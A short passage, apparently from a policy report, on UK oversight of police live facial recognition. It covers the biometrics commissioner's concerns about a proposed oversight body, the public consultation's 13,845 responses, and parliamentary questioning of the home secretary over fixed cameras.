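William Webster, the commissioner who now oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan but asked whether the new body's resources and expertise would match its responsibilities. He also wants more detail on the body's powers to audit and inspect, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. His office had argued in its *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation* that voluntary standards and self-regulation can't be relied on to protect human rights.

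The public could comment on the plan but not block it. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports that the consultation drew 13,845 responses and that many people wanted face recognition only in exceptional cases. The government's response came alongside plans to use the technology for general immigration enforcement. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reports that Lord Foster of Bath asked the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, in the House of Lords why she had let forces move from vans to fixed cameras before settling the law. She replied that the technology already had a legal basis, and the High Court had upheld the London force's policy in April. Under Green's proposal, approval would have come before the cameras were introduced.
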